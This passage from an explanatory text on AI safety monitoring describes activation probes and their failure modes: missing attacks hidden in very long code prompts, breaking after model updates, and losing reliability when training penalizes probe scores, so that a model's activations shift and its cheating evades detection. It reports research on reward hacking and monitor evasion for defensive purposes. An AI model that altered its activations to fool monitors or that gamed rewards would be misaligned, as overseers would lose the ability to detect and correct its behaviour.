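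Activations don't necessarily become more revealing when a model's written reasoning becomes less so. A probe trained on labels based on written reasoning may learn to detect only the cases that the reasoning already shows. To test whether it detects others, a developer needs cases where the truth is known in some other way. For example, they could change the expected answers in a programming test and see which solutions still produce the old ones. If the probe had flagged those runs while the written reasoning showed no sign of a problem, it would be providing information that the reasoning didn't. Even so, activations aren't a guaranteed substitute for written reasoning, because models can sometimes alter the activations a monitor reads.

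### Long texts and new versions

The Gemini results show that a detector can work on the texts used to build it but fail on others. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts. Some test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, with an attack request before, after or within the code. A type of probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% in these long ones.

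The probe fails because the attack's share of the total weight shrinks as the prompt grows. Suppose the probe gives one token in the attack a weight of 150 and every other token a weight of 1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the attack token has 150/249, or 60%, of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it has less than 0.02%, so the probe's output depends almost entirely on the ordinary code.

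With a maximum over tokens instead of a weighted average, the same kind of probe missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of the long harmless prompts. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, which kept both error rates low. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

None of this solved the problem of attacks spread over several turns or disguised by another model. A single error rate for a monitor would hide these weaknesses, so it is better to report a separate rate for each kind of text, as with the subtopics in an audit.

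Updating the model can also break a probe. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* treats this as a separate problem from accuracy on new texts. Suppose a probe uses the medicine vector from the first section, (0.6, 0, 0.8), and triggers an alarm when a score is above 2. A text with medicine at strength 3 scores 3 and triggers the alarm. If further training moves the model's direction for medicine to (0, 0.6, 0.8), the same text scores 3 × 0.64, or 1.92, and no longer triggers it. The scores still look ordinary, so people may not notice the failure.

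A text classifier doesn't have this problem, since it doesn't depend on the model's internal directions. For a probe, the developer should run a fixed set of labelled texts through every new version and check both error rates before release. If either rate has changed, the developer can train a new probe on the same texts.

### Training a model against its monitor

A developer with a good detector for cheating may want to use it in training, by lowering the reward whenever the detector flags cheating. This can reduce cheating, but it can also make the detector unreliable. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a detector that works early in training may later stop working, because training also rewards cheating that the detector misses.

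When the penalty comes from an activation probe, training can lower it in two ways. It can make the model less likely to cheat, which is what the developer wants, or it can change the activations that accompany the same cheating so that the probe gives a lower score. The second change is like the shifted medicine vector, except that here training pushes the direction away from the probe.

Fel and colleagues tested how the training method affects a probe's reliability when its score is used in training. If the developer treats the score as a fixed number, training can respond to it only by changing which actions the model tends to take. If training instead calculates how each parameter affects the score, it can also lower the score directly. In their experiments on reward hacking, the original probe remained largely reliable under the first method but became much less reliable under the second,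 even when the training suppressed the cheating.

In most settings, a new linear probe trained on the model's changed activations could detect the concept again. In others, the concept had disappeared from the layer or remained only in a form that a linear probe couldn't detect. A low score from the old probe is therefore no evidence that the cheating has stopped. The developer also has to look at behaviour and fit a new probe to examples whose labels don't depend on the old probe.

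Fel and colleagues got better results by running the answers through a frozen copy of the original model. In a test on harmful content, this method produced a less harmful model than probes that the researchers kept updating during training, at the same level of usefulness. It also left the concept easier to monitor afterwards. The frozen copy takes extra computation, but training can't change its activations to improve the score.

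Hu and colleagues tried to avoid penalizing the model. When their monitor detects cheating, training stores what the model learns from that attempt in a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete at the end. In their experiments, this could remove even cheating the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.
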